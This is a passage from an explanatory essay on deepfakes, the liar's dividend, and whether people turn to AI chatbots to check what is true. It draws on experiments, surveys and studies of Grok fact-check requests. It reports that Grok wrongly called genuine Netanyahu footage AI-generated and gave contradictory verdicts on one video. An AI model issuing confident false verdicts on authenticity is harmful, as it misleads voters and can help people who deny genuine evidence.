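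But Grohmann and colleagues didn't include a politician who stayed silent. An apology for being drunk at work is a confession, so it may have lowered the leadership ratings without the lie raising them at all. The lie made people more suspicious of the clip by about one point on a seven-point scale, but that suspicion accounted for only about a sixth of the gap in ratings. Most participants were students, and none could vote for either politician. They watched the clips in English, which may have made slurred speech harder for them to judge.

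Even after reading the apology in which Phelan supposedly admitted the incident, people rated his genuine clip at 4.1 on a scale where 4 meant "undecided" and 7 meant "technically manipulated". Comey's clip drew less suspicion, at 3.3. At least some viewers in 2024 were unsure about a real video even when the person in it had confirmed it.

The finding that denials mostly fail against video is therefore best read as describing 2021 and 2022. Grohmann and colleagues give a reason to expect a different result today, but their experiment can't show how much a liar gains by calling a real recording fake instead of saying nothing.

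### Denials outside the laboratory

Some real-world denials fail badly. Early in Sudan's civil war in 2023, a leaked recording captured the politician Mubarak Ardol and others making damaging remarks about the 2018 revolution and prominent politicians. Ardol posted on X that AI had generated it, but the recording was genuine. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) classified 105 of the most-liked comments under his post and found that 91.4% distrusted his claim and 1.9% believed it. The most common reason for distrust was that the recording seemed too complex for AI, with its overlapping voices, local jargon and inside jokes. That was a reasonable argument in 2023, but it is much weaker now that voice generators have improved.

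Mohamed compared this with 106 comments on a recording that was fake. In March 2024 the presenter Jonny Gould shared AI-generated audio in which Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to plan an attack on civilians. Of the comments, 82.1% expressed distrust of the post and 9.4% expressed trust. But only 10.3% of the themes Mohamed found in the distrustful comments concerned AI, while 37% concerned the source. Some commenters believed the audio was real and defended what al-Burhan seemed to be ordering.

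These numbers don't measure what Sudanese people in general believed, because popular comments are a poor sample of opinion and the "distrusting" label covered doubts about the whole post as well as the recording. The comments do suggest why Ardol fared so much worse than the politicians in the experiments. His audience was following a live dispute and already had firm views about him, and many commenters cited his reputation or demanded that he stand by his words. Most participants in the Schiff experiments were given only a few lines about someone who had left politics.

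A denial can also help the person who makes it without persuading anyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) points out that a defendant in an international criminal trial who calls a video fake can delay the case and force the other side into expensive disputes between experts. The mayor needs even less, since his denial only has to last until the election.

Vague denials are especially hard to disprove. On 21 October 2026, four days after serious riots in France, President Emmanuel Macron complained to reporters in Doha about AI-generated images of events that had never happened. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) draws on reports by AFP, the Associated Press, Reuters and Le Monde. Macron may well have been right, since Le Monde had described apparently AI-generated pictures of the protests. But Reuters had also documented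 real fires and clashes, and the Associated Press noted that he did not identify the images he meant. His complaint is therefore not a confirmed case of a leader dismissing genuine footage, but it leaves someone who has seen a real video of the riots unsure whether he was disputing it.

Sometimes the public calls a genuine recording fake, and the person in it tries to prove that it is real. Mohamed treats this as a separate problem from the liar's dividend because it can arise when nobody is trying to escape blame. It happened to Netanyahu in March 2026, before and after the café video. Between 9 and 17 March, the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six social networks, according to figures Tuquero obtained from a monitoring tool. Fittarelli, the Citizen Lab researcher, told the New York Times that Netanyahu's need to prove he was alive showed that "the risk cuts both ways".

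### What a third party's verdict does to the dividend

In study 2, some participants read the uncertainty denial and then a short statement, supposedly from a non-partisan fact-checking organisation, saying that the politician disputed the story but the evidence showed they had made the comments. The denial alone raised support by 0.08 standard deviations compared with silence, but when the statement followed it, support was 0.01 lower than after silence, so the dividend disappeared.

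That is encouraging, but the fact-check was tested under favorable conditions. The gain it removed was small and only borderline significant, and the scandal was presented in text. Participants also saw the correction immediately and saw no reply to it, whereas a real politician would probably respond. They didn't have to look for the correction either. When the researchers offered them links about spotting fake news and deepfakes at the end, fewer than 2% clicked.

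Fact-checks can also help people who are falsely accused. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) tested invented scandals on 2,085 people. Fake videos damaged politicians' reputations, but text-only fakes did not. Journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage.

An AI advisor could give the voter a similar verdict within seconds, which would remove the delay the mayor is counting on. But the fact-checker in study 2 was always right, whereas an AI advisor might wrongly call a genuine recording fake. That would support the lie, and the voter may think the AI has no stake in the matter.

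Grok repeatedly called real footage of Netanyahu fake. On 12 March he gave a press conference, and X users pointed to a frame in which he seemed to have six fingers. The fact-checkers at Snopes and PolitiFact explained that the bulge of his palm only looked like an extra finger. But Grok told users the footage was AI-generated and cited the six fingers as proof, according to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that Grok also said of the café video that "nothing like this real event exists".

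Checking the footage was harder than either answer implied. Two computer scientists at Northwestern University analysed the videos for Tuquero and got mixed results. But they rejected one popular argument against the café video, because the date on the shop's terminal was in 2026, not 2024 as doubters said.

On 17 March Netanyahu posted another video, this time with the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee. Grok told one user that it was AI-generated satire with invented dialogue. NDTV reported that when another user asked a similar question, Grok answered that the video was authentic.

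## Whether fakes make people doubt genuine recordings and the news

Many viewers rejected Netanyahu's café video, although it was almost certainly genuine. Years of fakes, and of warnings about fakes, may have taught them to doubt video in general. But some may have wanted the rumour of his death to be true, and others may have mistaken the effects of compression for signs of fakery. Separating these explanations requires more than a single case, and experiments can do it if researchers measure belief in genuine items as well as in fakes.

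### Discernment and general scepticism

Suppose a town tests its residents on 100 genuine clips and 100 fakes, both before and after it runs a campaign about deepfakes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine clips believed | 70 | 50 |
| Fakes believed | 50 | 30 |
| Difference | 20 | 20 |
| Correct judgments out of 200 | 120 | 120 |

The town's residents now catch 70 fakes instead of 50, but they also reject 20 more genuine clips, so they are right exactly as often as before. They have become more sceptical of everything, but their discernment, which is how much more they believe genuine items than fake ones, hasn't changed.

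Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgments, measures discernment and scepticism separately. It assumes that each clip gives the viewer a stronger or weaker impression of fakeness, and that she calls the clip fake when the impression passes her threshold. If H is the share of fakes she calls fake, and F is the share of genuine clips she calls fake, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

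c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 30% becomes −0.52. Discernment is d′, which is 0 for someone who can't tell fakes from genuine clips at all. The threshold is c, which is positive for a viewer who tends to call clips genuine and negative for one who tends to call them fake. In the town, d′ stays at 0.52 after the campaign, while c falls from 0.26 to −0.26.

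A test with equal numbers of fake and genuine clips doesn't show how much scepticism can reduce accuracy when most clips are genuine. If 900 of every 1,000 clips that residents see are genuine, the campaign cuts their share of correct judgments from 68% to 52%. Scepticism improves accuracy only where fakes are common. In the earlier example of 1,000 towns with cheap fakes, 45 of the 65 bribery clips were fake, and the same shift would raise correct judgments about those clips from 56% to 64%.

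### How well people judge videos now

The best current figures on how well people tell AI videos from genuine ones come from *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of 973 American adults tested in November 2025. Each participant judged 18 silent videos of everyday scenes about health, the environment or entertainment. Half were genuine, and the researchers made the other half with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, with an average d′ of 0.66. They correctly identified 61.5% of the AI videos and 63.5% of the genuine ones.

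Participants called more than a third of the genuine videos AI-generated, but they mistook fakes for genuine videos about as often. Their average response bias (c) was 0.02, which is close to neutral and doesn't indicate widespread cynicism. People can misjudge many genuine videos simply because the task is hard, so a study that reports only the error rate on genuine footage can't show that people have become too suspicious.

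There is also little sign that people used to be much better at recognising genuine video. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* describes earlier experiments in which people recognised 60 to 75% of real videos and caught between 24% and 71% of deepfakes, depending on how good the fakes were. A 2024 meta-analysis of 56 studies by Diel and colleagues put average accuracy at 55.54%. The November 2025 participants fall within the older range for real videos, as do the 20 reviewers in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, who recognised 71.9% of genuine crisis footage and caught 60.3% of the generated videos. The comparison is rough because these studies used different clips and people. But if fakes had destroyed people's willingness to accept genuine video, the recent figures should be clearly lower than the older ones, and they aren't.

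Viewers doubt some kinds of genuine footage more than others. In *Synthetic Realities*, they often mistook real clips of natural environments for AI, and were more accurate with film and historical scenes.

Viewers' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Xue and colleagues divided their participants into four groups by accuracy. The least accurate group was right 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, but felt 62% certain on average. The most accurate group was right 82% of the time and felt 67% certain. Overconfident participants also leaned slightly towards calling videos human-made, so in this study overconfidence was linked more to believing videos were real than to suspecting they were fake.

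All these participants knew that some of the videos were fake, because their task was to find them. Someone scrolling through a feed may never wonder whether a video is fake. The third experiment in *Is Seeing Believing?*, run in September 2023, came a little closer to ordinary viewing. In it, 365 Americans watched a lecture about viruses, either unaltered or with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. The researchers asked only afterwards whether someone had digitally altered it. Of those who saw the unaltered lecture, 14% said yes, 39% didn't know and 47% said no.

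So fewer than half the viewers of an ordinary video said it was unaltered. Some may have had routine editing in mind, since the question didn't mention AI. But the same viewers rated the lecture's message 6.2 out of 7 for credibility. People can be unsure whether a video has been altered and still believe its message, at least when a stranger is explaining virology and nobody's reputation is at stake. When both face and voice were synthetic, 54% said the video was altered, and the credibility rating fell only to 5.6.

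### What exposure to a fake does

To find out whether fakes cause doubt, researchers have to choose at random who sees one. An early British experiment did this with a film in which the comedian Jordan Peele impersonates Barack Obama. Some of the 2,005 participants saw a short excerpt in which the fake Obama insults Donald Trump, and others saw the whole film, which reveals the trick. The researchers then asked participants whether Obama had ever said this about Trump. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) cites the experiment as evidence that deepfakes increase uncertainty.

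Only about 16% of those who saw an excerpt said he had, no more than among those who saw the whole film, which revealed the trick. But 35 to 37% of the excerpt viewers didn't know, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the whole film. The excerpts therefore left people unsure more often than they fooled them.

The experiment also linked this uncertainty to lower trust in news on social media, but the link was very weak. Seeing an excerpt made people 8.5 percentage points more likely to be unsure, and unsure people scored 0.175 points lower on a four-point scale of trust. Multiplying the two gives an average loss of 0.015 points, and the excerpts had no further effect on trust. This estimate is uncertain because only the videos were assigned at random, so unsure participants may have differed from the rest in other ways.

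The comparison also lacks a baseline group that encountered neither a fake nor a warning about deepfakes. Everyone in the experiment saw a fake, and those who saw the whole film also heard a warning. Being unsure about a fake is sensible, so to show that fakes damage trust in recordings, researchers would have to find that people who had seen one then doubted something genuine.

### What warnings do

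Ternovski and colleagues tested genuine videos directly in two American experiments in 2020. They placed a warning above some participants' videos. It said that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes and that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said, but it did not call the video itself fake.

In the first experiment, an actor played a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. The 1,396 participants saw either the genuine video or a deepfake version, with or without the warning, and rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the video was fake. The warning raised that rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the genuine video. The difference between these increases could be due to chance, but a warning that helped people spot fakes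 should have raised the rating more for the deepfake.

The second experiment used a genuine 2002 video of the Republican politician Mitt Romney promising to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants in the analysis knew that he was a Republican. The warning raised the share who thought the video was fake from 24.2% to 34.6%, and the average rating by 0.26 points. Slightly fewer people were undecided, so the warning did more than make people hesitate. It also made them 14.1 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion.

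This is the clearest evidence that talk of deepfakes can make people disbelieve genuine recordings. The participants' reaction may still have been reasonable. In the first experiment, they could not tell the genuine video from the deepfake even without a warning. A general warning gave them no way to distinguish the two, so it could only change how readily they believed both. As with the mayor's clip, a viewer who can't spot a fake should believe both kinds of video less once she learns that fakes are easier to make than she thought. Whether the participants became too skeptical depends on how common they should have thought such fakes were, and political deepfakes were rare in 2020.

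The setting probably exaggerated the effect as well. Participants read the warning just above the video, and many may have taken it as a hint about that clip. In ordinary life, people hear about deepfakes on the news and may not see a doubtful video for days or weeks. Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge this difference but add that people may also hear many warnings, not just one.

Other experiments suggest that such effects can fade quickly. Researchers gave more than 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong fact-checks, media-literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, then asked them to rate the accuracy of written claims. In the United States, coverage that stressed the problem of misinformation without putting it in context lowered ratings by 0.14 points for false claims and 0.13 for true ones, nearly the same pattern as in the imaginary town. Results were broadly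 similar in Poland, while Hong Kong showed no clear effects. Most of the interventions did not change trust in journalists, scientists and other institutions. When the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared.

Fact-checks that named the source of a false claim did better than other messages. They lowered belief in false claims by 0.35 points and in true claims by 0.11, so they improved people's ability to tell the two apart. Unlike general coverage of misinformation, a fact-check identifies which claim is false.

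Training can help for the same reason, if it teaches people where to look. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested five kinds of short training on 1,200 Americans. Some participants learned the common signs of deepfake images from text or pictures. Others practised with feedback, played a detection game or read about how AI makes the images. The training raised discernment by up to 13 percentage points, and participants trusted real images as much as before.

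That result contradicts the idea that teaching people about deepfakes always makes them more cynical. But it concerns still images, and lessons about visible flaws go out of date as generators improve. Such lessons can also make people doubt genuine recordings, as when people counted six fingers in real footage of Netanyahu.

### Doubt without fakes

People also doubt genuine recordings for reasons largely unrelated to technology. Barari, Lucas and Munger ran two experiments in autumn 2020 with 5,724 Americans. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, they found little evidence that deepfake videos were especially good at fooling voters. Participants were more likely to doubt a scandal when it reflected badly on their own party, whatever the evidence for it.

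A supporter of the mayor may therefore reject the restaurant clip just as his grandfather would have rejected a newspaper story. The liar's dividend depends on deepfakes giving him a better excuse, which they do, but he might have found another one without them. So when people publicly call a real video fake, it is hard to tell whether deepfakes caused the doubt. Ternovski and colleagues mention supporters of Donald Trump who suggested in January 2021 that his video conceding the election was a deepfake. Without deepfakes, those supporters might have said that someone had forced him to make it.

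The evidence on warnings is thus better than the evidence on fakes themselves. None of these experiments showed people a series of fakes from current generators and then tested whether they doubted genuine clips on other subjects, so the effect of living among convincing fakes is still mostly a guess. An experiment that did this would need a comparison group that saw only genuine clips. It would also need to wait at least a week before testing people, because the American effects faded so quickly.

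### Trust in the news

Trust in news has fallen. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its 2026 report. According to the University of Oxford's summary, only 37% said they trusted most news, the lowest share since the institute began measuring in 2015. Trust fell in 29 of the 48 markets, with the steepest declines in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru. Trust in the brands people use most held up better.

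Synthetic media probably doesn't explain much of this. Fakes spread easily across borders, so if they were the main cause, trust should have fallen almost everywhere, but it didn't fall in 19 markets. Local causes, such as a bitter election or a scandal at a broadcaster, could better explain such differences. Fakes might still matter more in some countries than in others, but showing that would require data on how many fakes people in each country see.

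Continued trust in familiar news brands doesn't show whether fakes make people doubt the news, either. People who keep seeing fakes on social media might lose faith in news generally but still trust the outlet they know. People who think their own newspaper is honest and others are biased would give the same answers, even if they had never seen a deepfake.

The British Obama experiment gives a rough idea of scale. If one deceptive video lowers trust by 0.015 points on a four-point scale, ten would lower it by 0.15 only if their effects added up and never faded. The experiment used a fake made before the current generators and measured only trust in news on social media, so today's effect could be larger. Still, an effect that small could contribute to the decline without being its main cause.

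Falling trust in news may also lead people to doubt genuine recordings, even if the number of fakes stays the same. A reader who has stopped trusting a newspaper has less reason to believe the footage it publishes.

### Trust in recordings themselves

*Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,403 UK adults from 31 May to 5 June 2024. It covered trust in recordings more directly than questions about "most news", which don't reveal whether people trust recordings. When asked how far they trusted that online audio and visual content was genuine, 65.1% of respondents said somewhat, 4.8% said very much, and the remaining 30.1% trusted it little or not at all.

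Of the same respondents, 90.4% were at least somewhat concerned about the spread of deepfakes, and 92.1% were concerned that deepfakes would increase distrust in information. Most therefore feared a general loss of trust that they did not report in themselves. Sippy and colleagues suggest that people answer differently about society than about their own lives.

They also conclude that the public might need to be more sceptical, but that doesn't follow from these numbers. If most of the clips people came across in 2024 were genuine, trusting such content "somewhat" was about right. Encouraging people to doubt all clips more would then have made them wrong more often, so they needed to know which ones to doubt.

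Worry about political deepfakes was also much more common than experience of them. Sippy and colleagues asked respondents about six that had circulated in Britain, such as false audio of Keir Starmer swearing at his staff, and some that the researchers had invented. On average, 9.1% of respondents said they had seen a given deepfake that had circulated, but 3.5% said the same of an invented one. Subtracting these false memories leaves fewer than 6% who had probably seen a typical item on the list. Many people must have learned to fear political deepfakes mainly from hearing about them, so the experiments on warnings may describe the situation in 2024 better than those on exposure.

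The survey can't show whether trust in recordings has declined, because it was conducted only once. It also predates the video generators of 2025 and 2026. Repeating it with the same questions would be one of the simplest ways to find out whether those tools have changed anything.

Only 17.4% of respondents were confident that they could recognise a fake, while 66.1% were unsure. From a list of options, 54.4% said they would trust fact-checking organisations to detect deepfakes reliably, 46.3% chose scientific experts and 36.9% chose "AI-based technologies". They could pick several, so choosing AI did not mean rejecting the fact-checkers. In mid-2024 many may also have been thinking of specialised detection software, so the 36.9% does not measure trust in chatbots. Comparing each person's answers would be a first test of substitution, showing whether the 30.1% who put little trust in online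 recordings were more likely than others to choose AI.

Sippy and colleagues also asked people what they would do if they suspected something was a deepfake. The most common answers were to avoid engaging with it (54.9%) and to report it to the platform (52.1%). Only 31.6% would look into where it came from, and 29.5% would use a fact-checking tool. Ignoring a suspicious clip does little harm when it shows a celebrity selling kitchen knives, but a voter who ignores the mayor's clip may be ignoring genuine evidence of a bribe.

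## Whether people are turning to AI to settle what is true

The Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* reports how people in dozens of countries said in 2025 they would usually check important online news they suspected was false. According to the transcript of the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast*, 38% would turn to a news source they trusted, 35% to official sources such as government websites and 33% to search engines. People under 35 named trusted news about as often as older people did, but were much more likely to name AI chatbots, social media and other users' comments.

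Of all respondents, 13% didn't know what they would do, compared with 29% of those who couldn't say where they stood politically. These people may be the most likely to give up on checking, but many of them may never have checked anything, so the figures don't show that fakes made them give up.

People who distrusted the news were less likely to turn to it. In Denmark, Finland and Sweden, where trust is fairly high, about half of respondents would check with a news source. In France, Italy and Spain, trust was lower and fewer people would check with the news. For AI to replace the news, distrustful people would also have to turn to AI, and they could just as easily ask a friend, look at a government website or do nothing. All these answers describe intentions. When Schiff and colleagues offered participants links about spotting fakes, fewer than 2% clicked.

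### Getting news from AI and checking a claim with it

The share of people who get news from AI chatbots each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news and what it means for journalism* (2026), but only 1% called AI their main source. Growth was strongest in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. Reported use in some of those places is probably too high, because the samples in India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa represent younger English speakers, not the whole population.

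American figures vary greatly with the wording of the question. The table's May 2026 figures come from Gallup's *Use of AI to Get News in U.S. Is Rare*, a survey of 2,062 adults. The October 2025 figure comes from Shin's *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (2026), which describes a survey of 2,954 adults by the Weidenbaum Center at Washington University in St. Louis. The remaining figure is from the Pew Research Center.

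| What people reported | Date | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI is one of their top three news sources | May 2026 | 2% |
| They rely on AI a great deal or a fair amount for news | May 2026 | 7% |
| They get news from chatbots often or sometimes | 2025 | 9% |
| They got political information from a chatbot in the past week | October 2025 | About 20% |
| They rely on AI for news at least a little | May 2026 | 42% |

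Even the 20% includes people who came across politics while using a chatbot for something else. When Shin asked everyone in that 20% what they had used chatbots for that week, only 33% of them, or about 7% of all Americans, said finding information about politics.

None of these questions is about checking a claim. Suppose the voter gets her news from local radio and uses a chatbot only once all year, to ask whether the mayor's clip is real. She would tell Gallup that she relies on AI "only a little" or not at all, yet the chatbot's answer could decide her vote. Her neighbour might ask a chatbot for the headlines every morning and never ask whether anything is true. Low figures for news therefore don't rule out an important role for AI in disputes, and rising figures don't show that more people use it to settle what is true.

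The 2026 Reuters Institute survey comes closer to the voter's question because it covers what people use chatbots for. Among people who used them for news, 42% asked follow-up questions, 35% got the latest news and 33% asked whether a news source was reliable. If a tenth of people get news from chatbots and a third of those ask about sources, about 3 people in 100 use chatbots this way. But they may not be checking a doubtful clip, since someone can ask whether a newspaper is reliable without having seen one.

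Few figures distinguish between using chatbots to get news and using them to check it. The Global Filipino Magazine's *More Filipinos now worried about fake news online than ever before* reports that in the Philippines in 2025, 9% of younger people used chatbots for news and 10% used them for verification. Although the percentages are similar, the two groups may not be the same people.

*Action, Ease & Personalization* draws on interviews with 53 weekly chatbot users in the United States and India in October 2025. Interviewers from CNTI, a research centre that studies news and technology, watched people use chatbots and reviewed past chatbot conversations with them. Nobody relied only on chatbots to find out what was happening. Interviewees moved between chatbots, news sites, search engines and official sources, and sometimes asked a chatbot about a story they already knew but didn't believe.

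Some users also check what chatbots tell them. The Reuters Institute found that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original sources, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Of those who click through, 51% want more detail. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 44% want to verify facts and 43% want to find out about the source. Both of these reasons were more common among chatbot users than among people who clicked through from search engines or social media.

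But people probably overstate how often they do this. CNTI found that interviewees rarely felt the need to click, because they took links as a sign that the answer was accurate. They checked mainly when an answer contradicted their expectations or when a lot depended on it, and several did so by asking a second chatbot the same question. A voter who checked the mayor's clip this way would be relying on a second AI advisor that might share the first one's weaknesses.

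### Do people who distrust the news turn to AI?

In the 2026 Reuters Institute survey, 20% of respondents trusted news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted most news. GIJN reports 32% for news found through search engines and 22% for news on social media. Among people who use chatbots, 44% trusted news from them, compared with 17% of those who don't. People who already trust chatbots could be more willing to try them, or people could come to trust them through use, and a single survey isn't enough to tell which.

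The best hint of substitution in that survey is that asking a chatbot to assess a news source ranks high among uses in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low, and in Hong Kong and Turkey, which score low on press freedom. People there may want another opinion on their newspapers because they can't rely on them.

The ranking is weak evidence, though, because it only shows which uses are most common among chatbot users, so a use could rank first in a country where hardly anyone uses chatbots for news. National averages can also mislead about individuals. Suppose that in one country 60 people in 100 trust the news and 4 ask chatbots about sources, while in another 30 trust the news and 8 ask. More people ask in the less trusting country, but all 8 could be among the 30 who trust the news, perhaps because they have found a few good outlets and want help avoiding the bad ones.

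Even if the same people distrusted the news and used chatbots more, that wouldn't show that distrust led them to chatbots. A chatbot that repeatedly warns people about biased newspapers could reduce their trust in them. Or both could result from spending a lot of time online, where people see more complaints about journalists and more invitations to try AI. In Hong Kong and Turkey, people may also distrust the news because of political pressure on the press, which is unrelated to deepfakes.

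Comparing Americans by party provides a better test, because trust in traditional media differs widely between parties within the same country. In October 2025, Shin found that 37% of Americans trusted political information from traditional media at least most of the time, while 20% trusted social media and 12% trusted chatbots. More than half of Democrats trusted traditional media, compared with roughly a quarter of Republicans. But trust in chatbots was about one in ten among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Similar shares of Republicans (22%), independents (20%) and Democrats (19%) had got political information from a chatbot in the past week.

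If distrust of the news strongly pushed people towards AI, that gap of at least 25 points should have made Republicans more likely than Democrats to trust chatbots. Even if only one in five of the Republicans who account for the gap had come to trust chatbots instead, Republican trust in chatbots would be about five points higher than Democratic trust. A survey of this size could miss a difference of a point or two, but it should detect one of five. The American Press Institute's *While average confidence in news sources remains low* describes the same pattern among Americans aged 13 and over. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to have confidence in local news (25% to 14%) and national news (22% to 9%), but the parties didn't differ significantly on chatbots.

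This is fairly strong evidence against a general shift from distrusted news to trusted AI, but narrower shifts are still possible. Republicans have distrusted the press for decades, and those who have long relied on conservative outlets may not need a replacement. Someone who lost trust last month might behave differently. People can also follow advice from a source they say they don't trust. *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (LSE USAPP blog, 2025) describes Isolde Hegemann's September 2025 experiment with 1,450 Republicans and reports that AI fact-checks could reduce their likelihood of sharing false information more than traditional fact-checks do.

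Age predicts trust in chatbots better than party does. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, 17% trusted chatbots for political information, compared with 6% of those aged 65 and over. But roughly four in ten people in every age group trusted traditional media, which suggests that young people's greater openness to AI has more to do with familiarity with technology than with disillusionment with the press.

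Chatbot users also tend to follow the news closely. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the most intensive news consumers used chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who got news once a day. People who follow the news closely may not trust it, and use was above average at both political extremes, at 16% on the far left and 15% on the far right. But there is little sign that people are abandoning news organisations for AI. In the American Press Institute survey, people who paid for or donated to news were slightly more likely than others to credit chatbots with getting facts right (13% compared with 8%).

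The CNTI interviews fit substitution better. Interviewees generally trusted chatbots and distrusted the news media, apart from outlets they had chosen themselves. They forgave chatbots for wrong answers and kept using them. But the researchers recruited only people who already used chatbots every week, so it is unsurprising that most liked them. Distrust of the news is also common among people who never use AI. The interviewees complained about bias, commercial motives and sensationalism in the news, not about being unable to believe pictures.

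Evidence for spillover is equally hard to interpret. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 45% of Americans who don't use chatbots said doubts about accuracy were a major reason, and another 30% said they were a minor reason. Those doubts could come from fake videos or from chatbots' own mistakes. About half of people who get news from chatbots say they at least sometimes see news there they think is inaccurate.

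In a Gallup survey, 39% of Americans said they would trust a news organisation less just because it used AI to produce a story. The share was 43% among adults under 50 and 34% among older adults, even though the younger group relied more on AI for their own news. So the same people may accept a chatbot's answer when they ask for it but object when a newspaper uses AI.

### What X users ask Grok

Public posts on X record what people asked AI bots, whereas surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to report. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language requests to check a claim, sent to Grok and a similar bot from the AI search company Perplexity between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events.

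An earlier version of the study, which Indicator described in January 2026, counted almost 1.4 million requests between March and September, including 447,083 posts asking Grok to check other posts. The later version starts a month earlier, but that probably explains little of its higher total, because Grok began replying to posts only on 7 March. Both versions put the requests at 7.6% of interactions, so the number of interactions must have grown in proportion, from about 18 million to 22 million. The researchers therefore probably added posts to their data rather than counting more kinds of question as fact-checks.

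People who asked Grok to check something were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats. X's audience can't fully explain this, because people who asked Perplexity's bot on the same site were more likely to be Democrats. Republicans and Democrats may trust chatbots in general about equally and still prefer different ones, which national surveys miss.

Both Republicans and Democrats were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans, so users weren't simply asking the bots to attack their opponents. Both bots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. Renault and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters have produced similar results. A Republican who asks Grok about a Republican's post may want to know whether it is true, or may hope the bot will confirm it.

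Grok and Perplexity often gave different answers. When both rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and 13.6% of the time one called the claim true and the other called it false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through xAI's API did better, and their agreement with the fact-checkers was not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another.

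Renault and colleagues also tested whether people believe such answers, in an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Seeing an AI fact-check made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Responses split along party lines when participants knew that a check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. People do rely on these verdicts, at least when researchers show them one, but the experiment doesn't explain why people on X seek them out.

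Two other groups examined what users wanted from Grok. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, used an AI model to sort 169,137 requests from March to May 2025 by purpose. The most common purpose was getting information (36.6%), followed by checking whether something was true (17.8%). Another 12.5% asked Grok to take part in a debate, and 9.9% were jokes. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild*, similarly sorted 41,735 interactions from August to November 2025 and classed 51% as information seeking and 21.7% as fact-checking.

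These shares are more than twice the 7.6% that Renault and colleagues found. The studies cover different languages and dates, but their different definitions of a fact-check probably explain more of the gap. A model that reads a whole conversation may count a question as a fact-check even if the user never wrote "is this true?" It may also overcount. Mei and colleagues found that their model sometimes mistook people arguing with Grok for people seeking information or a fact-check. The evidence supports only a rough range for the share, from about 8% to 22%.

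Bobek and colleagues found that 79.8% of requests were replies in an existing thread, and Mei and colleagues found that fact-checking was especially common deep in long threads. There Grok often acted as what Mei and colleagues call a "truth arbiter", deciding a question that several users were disputing. In another role, "advocate", it supplied someone with arguments for a position. The researchers who labelled posts by hand mostly agreed about which role Grok was playing, but when they disagreed, it was often because they found it hard to tell whether a user wanted information or arguments to use against someone. Since some users do want such arguments, the number of requests is a poor measure of how many people would accept an answer they didn't like.

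Few people besides the user who asked see the answers. Half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours. If a user asks Grok about the mayor's clip under a popular post, the reply may influence her and a few people in the same argument, but most people who saw the clip never see the reply.

Bobek and colleagues describe use as widespread but shallow, because 76.8% of the users in their data called on Grok only once. But their data are a sample that misses some requests, so some of these users may ask Grok every week. If a sample included one request in ten, about 80% of the people who had asked five times and appeared in it at all would appear only once.

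The studies also disagree about whether Grok is replacing Community Notes. Renault and colleagues found that people proposed fewer notes after Grok arrived and suspected that they were using Grok instead, as Zhou and Hou had concluded from their projected trend. Bobek and colleagues call Grok a complement to Community Notes. In their data, few posts attracted both, Grok usually answered before a helpful note appeared, and requests to Grok did not predict whether anyone would later correct the post. Both accounts could be partly right, since volunteers might write fewer notes overall without avoiding the posts that Grok had judged. Indicator adds that Community Notes was declining slowly anyway, and that AI-written notes partly hid the decline.

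Requests to Grok have probably grown since these studies. The 1.67 million requests come to about 7,000 a day. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) used the same researchers' method and reported tens of thousands of users a day in March 2026. More distrust could explain the rise, but so could easier access, because xAI opened the feature to all X users in August 2025. War news and rumours about Netanyahu also gave people more to ask about in March 2026.

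DFRLab found X users asking Grok about footage from the 2025 war between Israel and Iran, including an AI-generated video of an airport. But logs of such questions don't show how much each user trusted video beforehand, or whether that trust had fallen, so researchers can't tell a person who has lost faith in recordings from one who has always asked a lot of questions.

### Does doubt send readers to a newspaper?

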